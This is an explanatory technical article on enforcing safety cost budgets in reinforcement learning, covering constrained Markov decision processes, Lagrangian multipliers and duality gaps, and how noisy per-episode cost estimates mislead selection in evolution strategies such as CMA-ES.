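# Evolutionary constraint handling under a safety cost budget for whole episodes

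## Cost budgets for episodes and search by evolution

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error how to act. The program learns a policy, a rule that picks an action in each state of an environment, and receives a reward after each action that measures how well it is doing. Designers who also worry about damage add a second signal, a cost, for events such as touching a hazard or breaking a speed limit. They then set a budget, which is the most cost a policy may accumulate in an episode, one run from start to end.

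Evolutionary algorithms are one way to search for such a policy. They run many candidates, add up each one's reward and safety cost over whole episodes, and build the next batch from those that did well. The field has long-standing techniques for handling constraints, but its usual test problems are engineering designs such as pressure vessels and welded beams, where a formula gives the exact constraint value. A policy's cost can only be measured by running episodes, and two episodes of the same policy can give very different totals.

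### The constrained Markov decision process

The standard formal model is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, define the version with a finite horizon by eight ingredients:

- a set of states and a set of actions
- transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), which give the chance of landing in state s′ after action a in state s
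- a reward r and a cost c for each transition, with c never negative
- a distribution from which the starting state comes
- a horizon H, the largest number of steps in an episode
- a budget d

A policy π generates an episode τ by choosing actions until the environment terminates or H steps have passed. The episode's total reward is R(τ) = r₀ + r₁ + … and its total cost is C(τ) = c₀ + c₁ + …, with no discount on later steps. The expected return J(π) = E[R(τ)] and the expected episode cost J_C(π) = E[C(τ)] are averages over the episodes that π could produce. The task is to maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

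Tetteh and Fleming use Safety-Gymnasium, a suite of simulated robot tasks, with episodes of H = 1,000 steps and a cost budget of d = 25 throughout. In the running tasks, each step above a speed threshold adds one unit of cost, so a robot may exceed the threshold on an average of 25 steps per episode.

Agnihotri, Ramachandran and colleagues (2024) stress in *e-COP* that the best policy for a fixed horizon generally depends on the time as well as the state. A detour whose benefit comes fifty steps later is worth taking at step 100, but not at step 990 if the episode ends before the benefit arrives. A search over policies that take only the state as input may therefore miss the optimum, however well it searches.

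Papers also differ on when the budget must hold. Gronauer (2022), in *Bullet-Safety-Gym*, evaluates a policy at the end of training and ignores the costs incurred during learning, which makes sense if the learning happens in a simulator. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires every policy that the learner runs to satisfy J_C ≤ d. Gronauer's reading suits evolutionary search, which learns from bad candidates as well as good ones. Below, "feasible" therefore describes a policy whose true expected cost is within budget, even if its ancestors exceeded the budget.

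### Expected, per-episode and chance constraints

The expected-cost constraint J_C(π) ≤ d limits only the average, so a single episode may exceed d by any amount. A per-episode constraint requires C(τ) ≤ d in every episode; *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) writes this, for discounted costs, as a condition that holds with probability 1. The chance constraint falls loosely between the two. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines it as a bound on the probability that the cumulative cost exceeds the threshold, P[C(τ) > d] ≤ ε. Setting ε to zero gives the per-episode constraint.

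Any policy that satisfies the per-episode constraint also satisfies the expected-cost and chance constraints, but neither of those two implies the other. Tetteh and Fleming give the example of a policy that has zero cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, which is within a budget of 25, but it fails any chance constraint with ε below 10%. A policy with zero cost in 99 episodes and a cost of 10,000 in one meets a 1% chance constraint, but its mean cost is 100. A policy can also exceed the budget in nearly every episode while its mean stays within it. For example, a cost of 25.2 in 99 episodes and zero in the hundredth gives a mean of about 24.95.

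Trained policies show the same gap. Tetteh and Fleming tested five standard safe-learning algorithms on the PointGoal1 navigation task with a cost budget of 25 per episode. Only constrained policy optimisation had an average cost under the budget, at 19, but the average in its worst tenth of episodes was 139. Its return was also only 2.9, while three of the others earned about 25. These figures come from three training runs with 100 test episodes each, so they are somewhat uncertain, but sampling is unlikely to explain a worst-tenth average more than five times the budget.

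*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) includes a small decision problem that shows how a policy can meet a budget on average but exceed it in many episodes. Going left earns one unit of reward, does one unit of damage and returns to the same state, while going right ends the episode. Suppose the budget is 5. A policy for the per-episode constraint goes left five times and then right, so it earns 5 and does 5 units of damage every time. The optimal policy for the expected-cost constraint that the paper considers goes left with probability 5/6 at each step. It also earns 5 and does 5 units of damage on average, but it goes left six or more times with probability (5/6)⁶, so about a third of its episodes exceed the budget.

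### When the policy must see what is left

Both policies in that problem receive the same reward. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs with Application to Constrained RL*, however, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2020) constructed a case in which the choice of constraint changes the best action. The budget is 0.5 and the policy makes one decision. Action a₁ always costs 0.5 and gives a reward of 0.5. Action a₂ costs 0 or 1 with equal probability and gives a reward of 0.8.

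Both actions are feasible under an expected-cost constraint, since each has an average cost of 0.5. The better choice is a₂, with an expected reward of 0.8 compared with 0.5 for a₁. Chen and colleagues use a rule that ends an episode as soon as its cost exceeds the budget. Under this rule, a₂ ends the episode before the reward arrives half the time, so its expected reward falls to 0.4 and a₁ becomes the better choice. A strict per-episode constraint also selects a₁, because it rules out a₂ entirely.

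Their other example concerns what the policy can observe. An unavoidable first action has a random cost, and then the policy chooses between a free action with a reward of 0.5 and an action that costs 0.5 with a reward of 1. The budget is again 0.5. (The paper prints the first cost as 0 or 1 with equal probability, but a cost of 1 would already break the budget; the example works if the first cost is 0 or 0.5.) The best policy takes the costly action only if the first step was free, for an average reward of 0.75. A policy that sees only the current state can't tell whether the first step was free. If it always takes the free action, it earns 0.5. If it always takes the costly action, it loses half its episodes to the stopping rule and also averages 0.5.

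The difficulty disappears in this example if the budget limits expected cost. The first step costs 0.25 on average, which leaves 0.25 of the budget. A policy that chooses between the two actions with equal probability uses exactly that amount on average and earns 0.75, without observing the remaining budget.

The usual way to handle per-episode budgets is to add the remaining budget to the state. Sootla and colleagues did this in *Saute RL* (2022), together with a reward that becomes infinitely bad once the budget is gone. In the form that Tetteh and Fleming use, the extra input starts at 1 and falls by cₜ/d at each step. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) claims that the extra input is often crucial for averaged constraints too. Methods that tabulate states need a separate entry for each combination of state and remaining budget, and Chen and colleagues note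 that the computation grows exponentially with the number of separate budgets. In an evolutionary search over neural networks, the remaining budget is just one more input. A policy that sees its remaining budget can still exceed it. When Tetteh and Fleming tried four such settings on PointGoal1, return collapsed before the worst episodes came anywhere near the budget.

From here on, the budget limits expected cost unless stated otherwise, because the main guarantees of CMDP theory apply to that constraint.

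### One generation of an evolution strategy

An evolution strategy treats a policy as a black box that takes a vector θ of policy parameters, typically the weights of a neural network, and returns a score. *The CMA Evolution Strategy* (Hansen, 2016) describes the cycle for minimising a score. When the score is to be maximised instead, one generation runs as follows.

1. Draw N candidates around the current centre m. Each is θᵢ = m + σyᵢ, where σ is the step size and yᵢ comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ.
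2. Run every candidate on whole episodes and score it.
3. Sort the candidates from best to worst.
4. Keep the best μ of them, often about half, and move the centre to their weighted average, w₁θ₍₁₎ + … + w_μθ₍μ₎. The weights add up to 1, and better candidates get larger ones.

The literature writes λ for the number of candidates. Here that letter is taken, since λ is the price on cost in a Lagrangian.

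A plain evolution strategy can leave Σ as the identity matrix, so that it samples equally in all directions, and lower σ on some schedule. CMA-ES, for covariance matrix adaptation, learns both. de Nobel, Vermetten and colleagues (2026), in *The Modular CMA-ES*, set out the two updates. The step-size rule keeps a running record q of recent moves of the centre, rescaled so that purely random selection would give q the typical length χ of a standard normal vector, and then multiplies σ by exp[k(‖q‖/χ − 1)] for a small constant k. If successive moves point the same way, q is long and σ grows; if they cancel out, q is short and σ shrinks. The covariance rule is

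Σ ← (1 − a − b)Σ + a·ppᵀ + b·(w₁y₍₁₎y₍₁₎ᵀ + … + w_μy₍μ₎y₍μ₎ᵀ),

where a and b are small learning rates and p is another running record of the centre's moves. Each product yyᵀ stretches the distribution along a direction that led to a good candidate, so the next generation samples more widely along it. The price is size. A network with 10,000 weights needs a matrix with about 50 million distinct entries, which is one reason why cheaper variants exist, among them one that adapts only the diagonal.

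In Hansen's scheme, the scores affect these updates only through the sorting in step 3, so doubling every return would change nothing. A constraint-handling technique therefore influences the search only through how it ranks the candidates. Two techniques that produce the same ranking produce the same next generation, even if their formulas differ.

De Nobel and colleagues implement seven options in CMA-ES software for handling candidates that fall outside given bounds, such as drawing again or reflecting the point back inside. These bounds apply to the parameters themselves, so the program can check them before it runs anything. It can't check a cost budget this way, because nobody can tell from ten thousand weights how often a robot will hit an obstacle.

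### Selection on two noisy numbers

For a policy with a budget, step 2 returns two estimates per candidate, its average total reward and its average total cost over the few episodes that the search can run. A candidate is apparently feasible if its estimated cost is at most d, and its violation is the amount by which that cost exceeds d, or zero if it doesn't. The search gets no information about which action in the episode caused the cost.

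Ranking candidates by both return and cost requires a rule. Gronauer ranks trained algorithms that meet the budget above those that fail it, and ranks those that meet it by return. This rule doesn't rank two candidates that both fail, and early in a search every candidate may fail. Evolutionary computation has six main ways to handle this.

- Penalty functions subtract from a candidate's return an amount that grows with its violation.
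- Rejection, also known as the death penalty, throws out every candidate whose estimated cost is over budget.
- Feasibility rules rank all apparently feasible candidates above all others, and sort the former by return and the latter by violation.
- Stochastic ranking sorts by pairwise comparisons, and when either candidate of a pair is over budget it lets chance decide whether return or violation settles the matter.
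- Augmented Lagrangians combine a learned price on cost with a quadratic penalty and adjust them as the search goes on.
- Pareto methods treat high return and low cost as two separate goals and favour candidates that no other candidate beats on one without losing on the other.

These families overlap. *A Review on Constraint Handling Techniques for Population-based Algorithms* (Rahimi, Gandomi and colleagues, 2022) lists stochastic ranking under both the penalty methods and the methods that keep objective and constraints separate. The techniques are also used outside evolution. For example, e-COP trains policies by gradients, and its loss also combines a multiplier with a quadratic term.

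Some work already combines evolution with constrained policies. In *Evolving Constrained Reinforcement Learning Policy*, Hu, Pei and colleagues (2023) rank a population of policies by stochastic ranking and also maintain a set of Lagrange coefficients. In *A Globally Convergent Evolutionary Strategy for Stochastic Constrained Optimization*, Diouane, Lucchi and Patil (2022) designed an evolution strategy that is guaranteed to converge using only estimates of the objective and the constraints.

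### Five policies and a budget of 25

One small example will serve for all six techniques. A search has produced five policies, and the budget is d = 25.

| Policy | Return | Mean episode cost | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 60 | 5 | 0 |
| A | 100 | 20 | 0 |
| B | 120 | 24 | 0 |
| C | 140 | 30 | 5 |
| D | 180 | 60 | 35 |

The costs in the table are true means, which a search would have to estimate. The returns count as exact, so that any mistake in selection comes from the cost side. E, A and B are feasible, and B is the best feasible single policy. (A policy that picks at random between B and C at the start of each episode can do slightly better within the budget; that belongs to the theory of multipliers and mixtures.)

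An evolution strategy that ignored cost and kept the best two of the five would keep D and C, which are both over budget, and move its centre towards them. Each of the techniques above has to prevent this without losing what C, which is only 5 units over, might contribute to the next generation.

The table gives each policy's mean cost but not how much the cost varies between episodes. Policy A might have a cost of 20 in every episode, or a cost of 100 in one episode out of five and zero in the rest. Only the first case would be feasible under a per-episode constraint, and the mean is much harder to estimate in the second. With ten episodes in the second case, the estimated mean is 10 times the number of episodes with a cost of 100. Three such episodes would put the estimate at 30, the same as C, even though A's true mean is within the budget.

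## What Lagrangian solvers guarantee

Most solvers for constrained Markov decision processes turn the budget into a price. The price is the multiplier λ, and the score of a policy is its Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d).

The objective L falls by λ for each unit of a policy's expected cost above the budget and rises by λ for each unit below it. While λ is fixed, the term λd is the same for every policy, so maximising L is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with reward r − λc at each step.

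A Lagrangian solver adjusts λ as it learns. It finds a policy with a high L at the current price, runs it for a few episodes, and updates the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(estimated cost − d)).

The step size η is small and positive. The Lagrange multiplier rises while the cost is over budget and falls while it is under, but never below zero.

Let g(λ) be the highest L that any policy reaches at a given λ. A feasible policy has J_C ≤ d, so its L is at least its return, and g(λ) can't be lower than J*, the best feasible return. Every λ therefore gives an upper bound on J*, and the duality gap is the distance between J* and the lowest of these bounds. For each policy, L is a straight line in λ, and g is the maximum of these lines, so g is convex. Its slope at λ is d − J_C for the policy with the highest L at that λ, so the update moves λ downhill on g. Papers call this dual descent, or dual ascent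 if they state the problem as a minimisation.

### No price selects the best feasible policy

The five policies from the previous section have these Lagrangian scores at four different prices:

| Policy | Return | Mean cost | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | λ = 3.2 | λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 60 | 5 | 80 | 100 | 124 | 140 |
| A | 100 | 20 | 105 | 110 | 116 | 120 |
| B | 120 | 24 | 121 | 122 | 123.2 | 124 |
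| C | 140 | 30 | 135 | 130 | 124 | 120 |
| D | 180 | 60 | 145 | 110 | 68 | 40 |

D scores highest when λ is below 4/3, C when it is between 4/3 and 3.2, and E when it is above 3.2. B is the best feasible policy of the five, but no value of λ gives it the highest score. The minimum of g is 124, at λ = 3.2, and B's return is 120, so the duality gap is 4 if the solver must choose a single policy from these five.

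A mixture policy that picks C with probability 0.8 and E with probability 0.2 at the start of each episode closes the gap. Its mean cost is 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 5 = 25, and its mean return is 0.8 × 140 + 0.2 × 60 = 124. That return equals the bound, so no mixture of the five policies can do better within the budget. Mixing B and C in a ratio of five to one gives a mean return of 123.3.

At this optimum, four in five episodes run C, which is over budget. The constraint holds only on average over the draw.

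A graph of return against cost shows why B is never the best policy. The best return for each budget follows a straight line from E to C and another from C to D. The slopes of these lines, 3.2 and 4/3, are the Lagrange multipliers at which the best policy changes. At B's cost of 24, the first line gives a return of 120.8, which is 0.8 higher than B's return.

### Why randomising removes the gap

The general argument uses a policy's occupancy measure, which lists, for each step h, state s and action a, the probability θ_h(s, a) that the policy is in s at step h and takes a. These probabilities satisfy linear equations. At step 1 they must match the starting distribution, and at each later step h the probability of reaching a state must equal the total flow into it from step h − 1. Expected return is the sum of r·θ over all entries, and expected cost is the sum of c·θ. A constrained Markov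 decision process is therefore a linear program in θ, even though J is not a concave function of the policy itself.

A weighted average of two occupancy measures satisfies the same equations, so it belongs to some policy. For the mixture of C and E, that policy chooses action a in state s at step h with probability

[0.8·θᶜ_h(s, a) + 0.2·θᴱ_h(s, a)] / [0.8·θᶜ_h(s) + 0.2·θᴱ_h(s)],

where θ_h(s) is the sum of θ_h(s, a) over actions. It draws at every step instead of once per episode and has the same expected return and cost as the mixture, although its costs may spread differently across episodes.

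*Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* (Altman, 1998) proves that, under suitable conditions, there is no duality gap for total expected cost with countably many states. It also gives a linear program that finds the best mixture of deterministic policies, and a mixture of two is enough when there is a single cost constraint. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that the gap is also zero for discounted problems with continuous states and actions. The proof treats the best return as a function of the budget. This function is concave, like the bent line through E, C and D, because an average of occupancy measures is also an occupancy measure. A standard theorem of convex analysis then implies that the gap is zero.

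The proof also needs Slater's condition, which requires at least one policy to have an expected cost strictly below d. This keeps λ bounded. In the example, J* is 124 and E's expected cost is 20 below d, so the best λ is at most (124 − 60)/20 = 3.2. If the budget were 5 instead of 25, E would be the only feasible policy and its expected cost would equal the budget. Every λ from 3.2 upwards would then be equally good, and nothing would bring λ back down if it drifted up.

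Some of the gap returns when the policy's form is limited. Paternain and colleagues bound the loss for a network that can match any policy's action probabilities to within a total difference of ε in each state. Their bound is proportional to ε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, and grows with the multiplier. They tested this on a grid where an agent could reach its goal by a safe bridge or by a shorter, unsafe one, which it had to avoid with 99% probability. The gap vanished when they solved the policy step exactly. It grew when they merged neighbouring squares so that the policy had to treat them alike, and with very coarse squares the agent didn't learn to reach the goal.

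Paternain and colleagues also caution that most networks in use output only the mean of an action distribution, and sometimes its variance, so they can't represent every policy. Evolution strategies often search over deterministic networks, which have no action probabilities to adjust. In theory this needn't matter when states are continuous and no single state has positive probability, because the policy can use the state as its source of randomness. For example, a robot could run C when the fifth decimal digit of its starting position is between 0 and 7, and E otherwise, but random mutation is unlikely to find such a rule.

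The result also depends on fixed transition probabilities. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives a small example in which a transition probability is known only to lie in an interval, and policies are judged by the worst case in that interval. The duality gap is positive in this example and disappears when the interval shrinks to a point.

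### Four kinds of guarantee

A gap of zero says that the right price gives the right value. It doesn't say that a solver will end up with a usable policy. Papers promise at least four different things under the heading of constraint satisfaction:

- a feasible limit: the policies settle down, and the policy they approach is within budget
- a feasible average: the mixture of all the policies that the solver produced exceeds the budget by at most a stated amount
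- safe learning: every policy that the solver runs during training is within budget
- a certificate: after a finite number of episodes, the solver can make a statement with confidence at least 1 − δ about the one policy that it returns

### The average is feasible even if no policy is

Running the update on the five policies shows how the average can be feasible without a feasible limit. The run starts at λ = 0 with η = 0.02 and exact costs, and the solver picks the policy with the highest L at each update. It picks D twice, which raises λ to 1.4, and then C eighteen times, which raises λ to 3.2, where C and E tie. If the solver then picks E, λ drops by 0.4, four updates with C bring it back to 3.2, and the cycle repeats forever. Over each cycle, the solver runs C in 80% of updates and E in 20%, the same proportions as the optimal mixture. A user who stops it at a random update in the cycle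 therefore gets C four times out of five.

In general, since max(0, x) is never less than x, the total excess of estimated cost over budget after K updates is at most (λ_K − λ₀)/η, and the average excess is at most that amount divided by K. In the example, λ_K never exceeds 3.2, so the average excess is at most 160/K, which is 0.16 after 1,000 updates. The multiplier tracks accumulated excess, so as long as it stays bounded, the average estimated cost must settle at or below the budget as K grows.

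*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) proves a version of this for long-run averages. The proof assumes that some policy meets every constraint with a margin, that rewards are bounded, and that cost estimates are correct on average. If the system always follows the best policy for the current λ and keeps updating λ, its long-run average satisfies the constraints with probability 1, and its average reward is within a constant times η of the optimum.

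Their example also shows that the optimal Lagrange multipliers can fail to distinguish the optimal policy from any other. An agent moves between a base and two regions, and must spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much as possible at the base. The optimal policy chooses between its two available moves with equal probability. The multiplier for each region acts as a bonus for time spent there. If both bonuses are below 1, the best response shuttles to and from the base, and if either is above 1, it stays in the region with the higher bonus. At the optimal multipliers, both equal to 1, every policy scores the same.

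Calvo-Fullana and colleagues therefore give the policy λ as an additional input and keep updating it after deployment. In the running example, such a system would run C for four episodes and E for one, in a fixed cycle. Solvers that change the policy gradually also cycle, but with a delay. In one such run, λ crossed the threshold after about 382,000 rollouts, and the policy switched about 8,000 rollouts later. λ kept rising in between, so violations grew larger before the policy switched.

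The alternative is to store all the policies and draw one at random for each use. This takes a lot of storage when the policies are neural networks. Averaging their weights into one network is not equivalent, because a network with weights halfway between those of C and E may behave like neither.

### Policies that settle down

Early proofs that Lagrangian solvers converge to a feasible policy rely on two timescales. The policy changes quickly and λ slowly, so λ is effectively constant while the policy updates. According to Paternain and colleagues, Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor used this approach to analyse reward constrained policy optimization (RCPO), a deep Lagrangian method from 2018. Separating the timescales removes the delay but not the cycle in the example, which arose even with an exact policy step.

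The more recent *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) changes the problem slightly so that it has a single stable answer. It adds τ times the policy's entropy (a measure of how random its choices are) to the return. Each λ then has exactly one best policy, which changes smoothly with λ.

The effect is easy to see when the only action is choosing one of the five policies. With τ = 1, the best response picks each policy with a probability proportional to exp(J − λJ_C). At λ ≈ 3.14, it picks C 64% of the time, B 20% and E 15%, with a mean cost of 25 and a return of 123.8. λ can settle at this value, and the final policy is then a single randomised policy within budget. Its return is only 0.2 below the true optimum, but most of its episodes still run C.

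Earlier guarantees for the last policy mostly assumed that episodes can start in every state, which is true of few real tasks. Lu and colleagues drop this assumption. Their simplest method, which makes one policy update per update of the Lagrange multiplier, needs on the order of 1/ε⁵ policy-gradient evaluations to come within ε of the optimum and of feasibility. If it first solves one policy problem accurately, the order falls to 1/ε^3.5, so halving the error takes about 11 times as much work. The results hold for discounted problems with finite tables of states and actions, and for policies that are log-linear in given features if those features are good enough. Only one of the earlier results they compare is for a finite horizon, and its order is 1/ε¹⁰, so halving the error takes about 1,000 times as much work. Their stated algorithm updates the multiplier using the exact expected cost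 of the current policy.

### Safe learning and its price

Safe learning is hard for a plain Lagrangian solver because it starts with λ at or near zero and raises λ only after observing a cost over the budget. In the example, every policy it runs during its first 20 updates is over budget.

Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy their algorithm runs during learning, and the one it returns, has an expected cost within budget. The proof covers problems with one or more rewards, finitely many states and actions, and a fixed horizon. The algorithm must be given one strictly safe policy and its costs in advance. Earlier papers proved such guarantees for a single reward under the same kind of assumption.

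The method puts no multiplier on cost. It estimates transitions, rewards and costs from the episodes so far and attaches an error margin to each. Rewards get the benefit of the doubt, which encourages exploration. The algorithm updates an occupancy measure towards higher reward and projects it back onto the set that might satisfy the budget. It then computes a pessimistic cost bound p for the resulting candidate, and at the start of the episode it runs the known safe policy instead with probability

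ψ = (p − d)/(p − γ₀),

or zero if p is within budget. Here γ₀ is the cost of the safe policy.

This formula makes the weighted average of p and γ₀ equal to d. If E is the safe policy, with a cost of 5, and C is the candidate, with a cost of 30 that is known exactly, then ψ is 5/25 = 0.2, which is the optimal mixture again. If the margin of error raises the bound on C to 45, ψ becomes 0.5, the return falls to 100 and the true mean cost is only 17.5. If all that is known about C is that an episode has 1,000 steps costing at most 1 each, the learner runs E in 98% of episodes. The guarantee averages over the random choice between E and C, so an episode that draws C still runs a policy whose expected cost is over budget.

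The algorithm returns a single policy built from the average of the occupancy measures. After T episodes, this policy's distance from the optimum shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, but the constants are very large. For a horizon of 1,000, a budget of 25 and a safe policy with a cost of 5, the leading term of the bound drops below a tenth of the maximum return only after more than 10²⁰ episodes, even if all hidden constants are 1. Such worst-case bounds are usually pessimistic, but this one provides no useful performance guarantee for a task of this size.

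Li and colleagues also cover cases where the learner knows less in advance. If the learner knows a safe policy but not its costs, it first runs that policy until it has established a margin, and the guarantee still holds. If it knows neither, the total violation over training is bounded by a constant instead of being zero.

The statement about the returned policy certifies its mean cost, which limits the costs of single episodes only loosely. If the mean is 25 and costs are never negative, up to a quarter of episodes could cost 100 or more. An (ε, δ) certificate limits that share directly. A solver can obtain one without tables by testing the final policy on fresh episodes, as a later section describes.

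### RCPO, PID Lagrangian and CPO

The proofs for finite tables do not cover the neural networks that control simulated robots. Constrained policy optimization (CPO), from 2017, is one of three deep learning methods that shaped that field. To keep learning safe, it searches at each update for the policy with the highest estimated gain in return among those that stay close to the current policy and have an estimated cost of at most d. Because CPO predicts the new policy's cost from data on the old one, a prediction error can put the new policy over budget. RCPO followed in 2018 with a learned Lagrange multiplier and two timescales.

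PID Lagrangian, from 2020, is designed to reduce the oscillation. The standard update adds up past excesses, which control engineers call integral control. PID Lagrangian also makes λ respond to the size of the current excess and how fast it is changing, so λ can rise before a large total excess has built up.

*AutoCost* (He, Zhao and Liu, 2023) tested CPO and a Lagrangian version of PPO, a common policy-gradient method, on the Safety Gym robot tasks. With a limit of 0.5, the average cost of both methods fell to about 0.5 and oscillated around it, but with a limit of zero, neither reached zero. This is partly because costs can't be negative, so no policy is strictly below a limit of zero and Slater's condition fails. Setting the limit below zero helped CPO, which reached zero cost at a limit of −1 but lost much of its return. It made no difference to the Lagrangian method.

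He and colleagues then repaired the solvers by evolving a population of 50 small networks, each of which added a cost signal. They trained agents on every signal and kept the tenth of the population whose agents had the lowest true cost. When more than a tenth reached zero, they selected among those by return. The best signals led both solvers to zero average cost in the tasks they tried. If costs are non-negative and their true mean is zero, virtually every episode has zero cost, so in this case an expected-cost constraint also gives the stricter guarantee.

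Agnihotri and colleagues attribute the instability near the limit to penalties that apply only once the policy is over budget, so behaviour changes abruptly at the threshold. Their quadratic term takes effect before the policy reaches the budget.

Recent evidence suggests these problems remain. When Lu and colleagues ran a standard primal-dual method, which updates the policy and the Lagrange multiplier together, on a problem with only two actions, the policy kept oscillating. Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that solvers for expected cost still frequently violate the limit in single episodes, because rare, high-cost episodes barely affect the mean. They constrain a high quantile of the cost instead, and report far fewer violations at a competitive return. In Tetteh and Fleming's tests, described in the previous section,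 only CPO kept its average cost within the budget. In practice, therefore, the deep solvers at best keep the average cost approximately within the budget.

### How the multiplier absorbs noise

Lagrangian solvers handle noisy cost estimates well because the update to the multiplier λ is linear in the estimated cost. An error of 10 in one estimate moves λ by only 10η, or 0.2 when η = 0.02, and a later, equal error in the opposite direction cancels it.

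The uneven version of policy A from the previous section costs 100 in one episode out of five, so its episode cost has a standard deviation of 40. The mean of ten episodes has a standard deviation of 12.6, which is too large to tell a true cost of 20 from one of 30. But over 100 updates of λ, the average of these errors has a standard deviation of only about 1.3. How the solver divides its episodes among updates also matters little. As long as the policy stays the same and λ stays above zero, ten updates from one episode each with η = 0.002 move λ exactly as far as one update from all ten with η = 0.02.

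In the running example, noise changes which updates run C and which run E, but their long-run shares stay at 80% and 20% as long as λ does not reach 4/3, where D takes over. A smaller η makes λ reach 4/3 less often but slows its climb from zero. Paternain and colleagues' bounds contain the same trade-off, since the number of updates is proportional to 1/η and the remaining error is proportional to η.

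This averaging has limits. When the budget isn't binding, the best value of the multiplier λ is zero. Since λ can't go below zero, noise can only push it up, which makes the solver slightly too cautious. The extra terms in PID Lagrangian also pass the latest error directly into λ unless the solver smooths them.

A consistent error in the cost estimates is more harmful, because no number of updates removes it. If the estimates are 3 too low on average and the budget is 25, λ settles where the true mean cost is 28. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues assume unbiased estimates, which is reasonable if the solver chooses a policy first and then measures its cost. The assumption fails if an evolution strategy picks its best candidate by score and updates λ with the cost from those same episodes, because a candidate is more likely to score best if its episodes happened to have low costs. Running the chosen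 policy on new episodes before updating λ makes the estimate unbiased again.

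## What noisy episode costs do to selection

An evolution strategy has to evaluate each candidate within one generation, from a handful of episodes, whereas a Lagrangian solver can spread the errors in its cost estimates over hundreds of updates. Kruisselbrink (2012), in *Evolution strategies for robust optimization*, points out that noise in a simulator's output affects both the objective and the constraints. Diaz and Handel (2015) warn that selection may then spread inferior candidates and eliminate superior ones. Under a budget, most of these mistakes happen close to the limit, where the best feasible policies often are.

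### How often four episodes give the wrong answer

If a policy runs for n episodes with costs C₁ to Cₙ, the estimate of its expected cost is Ĉ = (C₁ + … + Cₙ)/n. If the episodes are independent, this estimate is correct on average and has a standard error of s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of a single episode's cost. Halving the standard error therefore takes four times as many episodes.

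If the estimate is roughly normal, the policy looks feasible with probability

P(Ĉ ≤ d) = Φ((d − J_C)√n / s),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most z. *A Bayesian approach to constrained single- and multi-objective optimization* (2015) uses a formula of the same kind for several constraints. If their errors are independent, it multiplies one such factor for each constraint.

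Suppose s = 20 for all five policies in the running example and each is evaluated on n = 4 episodes, so the standard error is 10. The last column below gives the chance that each policy has the highest return among those that look feasible.

| Policy | True mean cost | Looks feasible | Chosen as best |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 5 | 98% | 10% |
| A | 20 | 69% | 22% |
| B | 24 | 54% | 37% |
| C | 30 | 31% | 31% |
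| D | 60 | 0.02% | 0.02% |

Policy C looks feasible 31% of the time, and policy B looks infeasible 46% of the time. The search labels all five policies correctly in only about one generation in four.

A few more episodes per policy don't change much. *Improving Evolutionary Strategies with Generative Neural Networks* (2019) used ten episodes per policy in its reinforcement learning experiments. With n = 10, C would still look feasible 21% of the time and B infeasible 44% of the time.

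The number of episodes needed, n, depends on the gap between the true cost and the budget. The gap equals 1.645 standard errors, the usual one-sided 95% threshold, when n is (1.645s/gap)². That is three episodes for E and 44 for A or C, but about 1,080 for B, whose gap is only 1. At 1,000 steps per episode, evaluating B alone would take more simulator steps than Tetteh and Fleming used to train a whole policy. Even then, B's estimate would be at least 1.645 standard errors below the budget only half the time. Raising this to 95% takes about 4,330 episodes.

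Real episode costs are also skewed, which makes the normal formula unreliable for small n. Gao and colleagues fitted normal curves to training costs from several robot tasks and found that they matched the upper tail poorly. A policy that costs 300 in one episode out of ten and nothing in the rest has a mean of 30, the same as C's. There is a 66% chance (0.9⁴) that four episodes all cost nothing and the policy looks feasible, whereas the normal formula gives 46%. Four zeros also make the estimate of s zero, so the error can't be detected from the data.

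### Lucky winners

As with multiplier updates, a cost estimate is biased downward if the search chose the policy because that estimate was low. When C passes the four-episode test, its estimated cost averages 18.6, although its true mean is 30. More candidates make the problem worse. Out of 100 policies identical to C, about 31 would look feasible, and the lowest of the 100 estimates would average about 5, which is E's true cost.

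Sorting by return adds to the bias. In the example, the policies over budget have the highest returns, so C beats B whenever C looks feasible.

How long a lucky estimate affects selection depends on the algorithm. Standard CMA-ES draws new candidates every generation, so a lucky estimate directly affects only one move of the centre. Other algorithms carry good candidates, called elites, into later generations, and if an elite is never re-evaluated, it keeps its lucky estimate. Even a program built on CMA-ES may store the policy with the best estimate so far and return it at the end.

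The effect occurs in MAP-Elites, an algorithm that keeps the best solution found for each of many types of behaviour. *Empirical analysis of PGA-MAP-Elites for Neuroevolution in Uncertain Domains* (2022) explains that one lucky evaluation can keep a solution in place of a truly better one. *Uncertain Quality-Diversity* (2023) re-evaluated solutions that MAP-Elites had kept and found that they performed worse than recorded. These experiments had no safety budget, but a solution with a luckily low cost estimate would survive in the same way.

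Re-evaluation only helps if the search counts failed tests as well as passes. If it tests C ten times, with four episodes each time, and accepts C after any single pass, C gets in with probability 1 − 0.69¹⁰, or about 0.975. If it averages the same 40 episodes instead, C looks feasible only about 6% of the time.

A permanent label can still be reasonable if the test is strict enough. In *A Confidence-Driven Evolutionary Algorithm for Noisy Optimization with Joint Chance Constraints*, Halim, Singh and Ray (2026) never withdraw the label "feasible", but they grant it only if a 99% confidence interval for the probability of meeting the constraints has a high enough lower end. Each check wrongly passes an infeasible solution at most 0.5% of the time, so the probability that such a solution passes at least one of ten checks is at most 5%.

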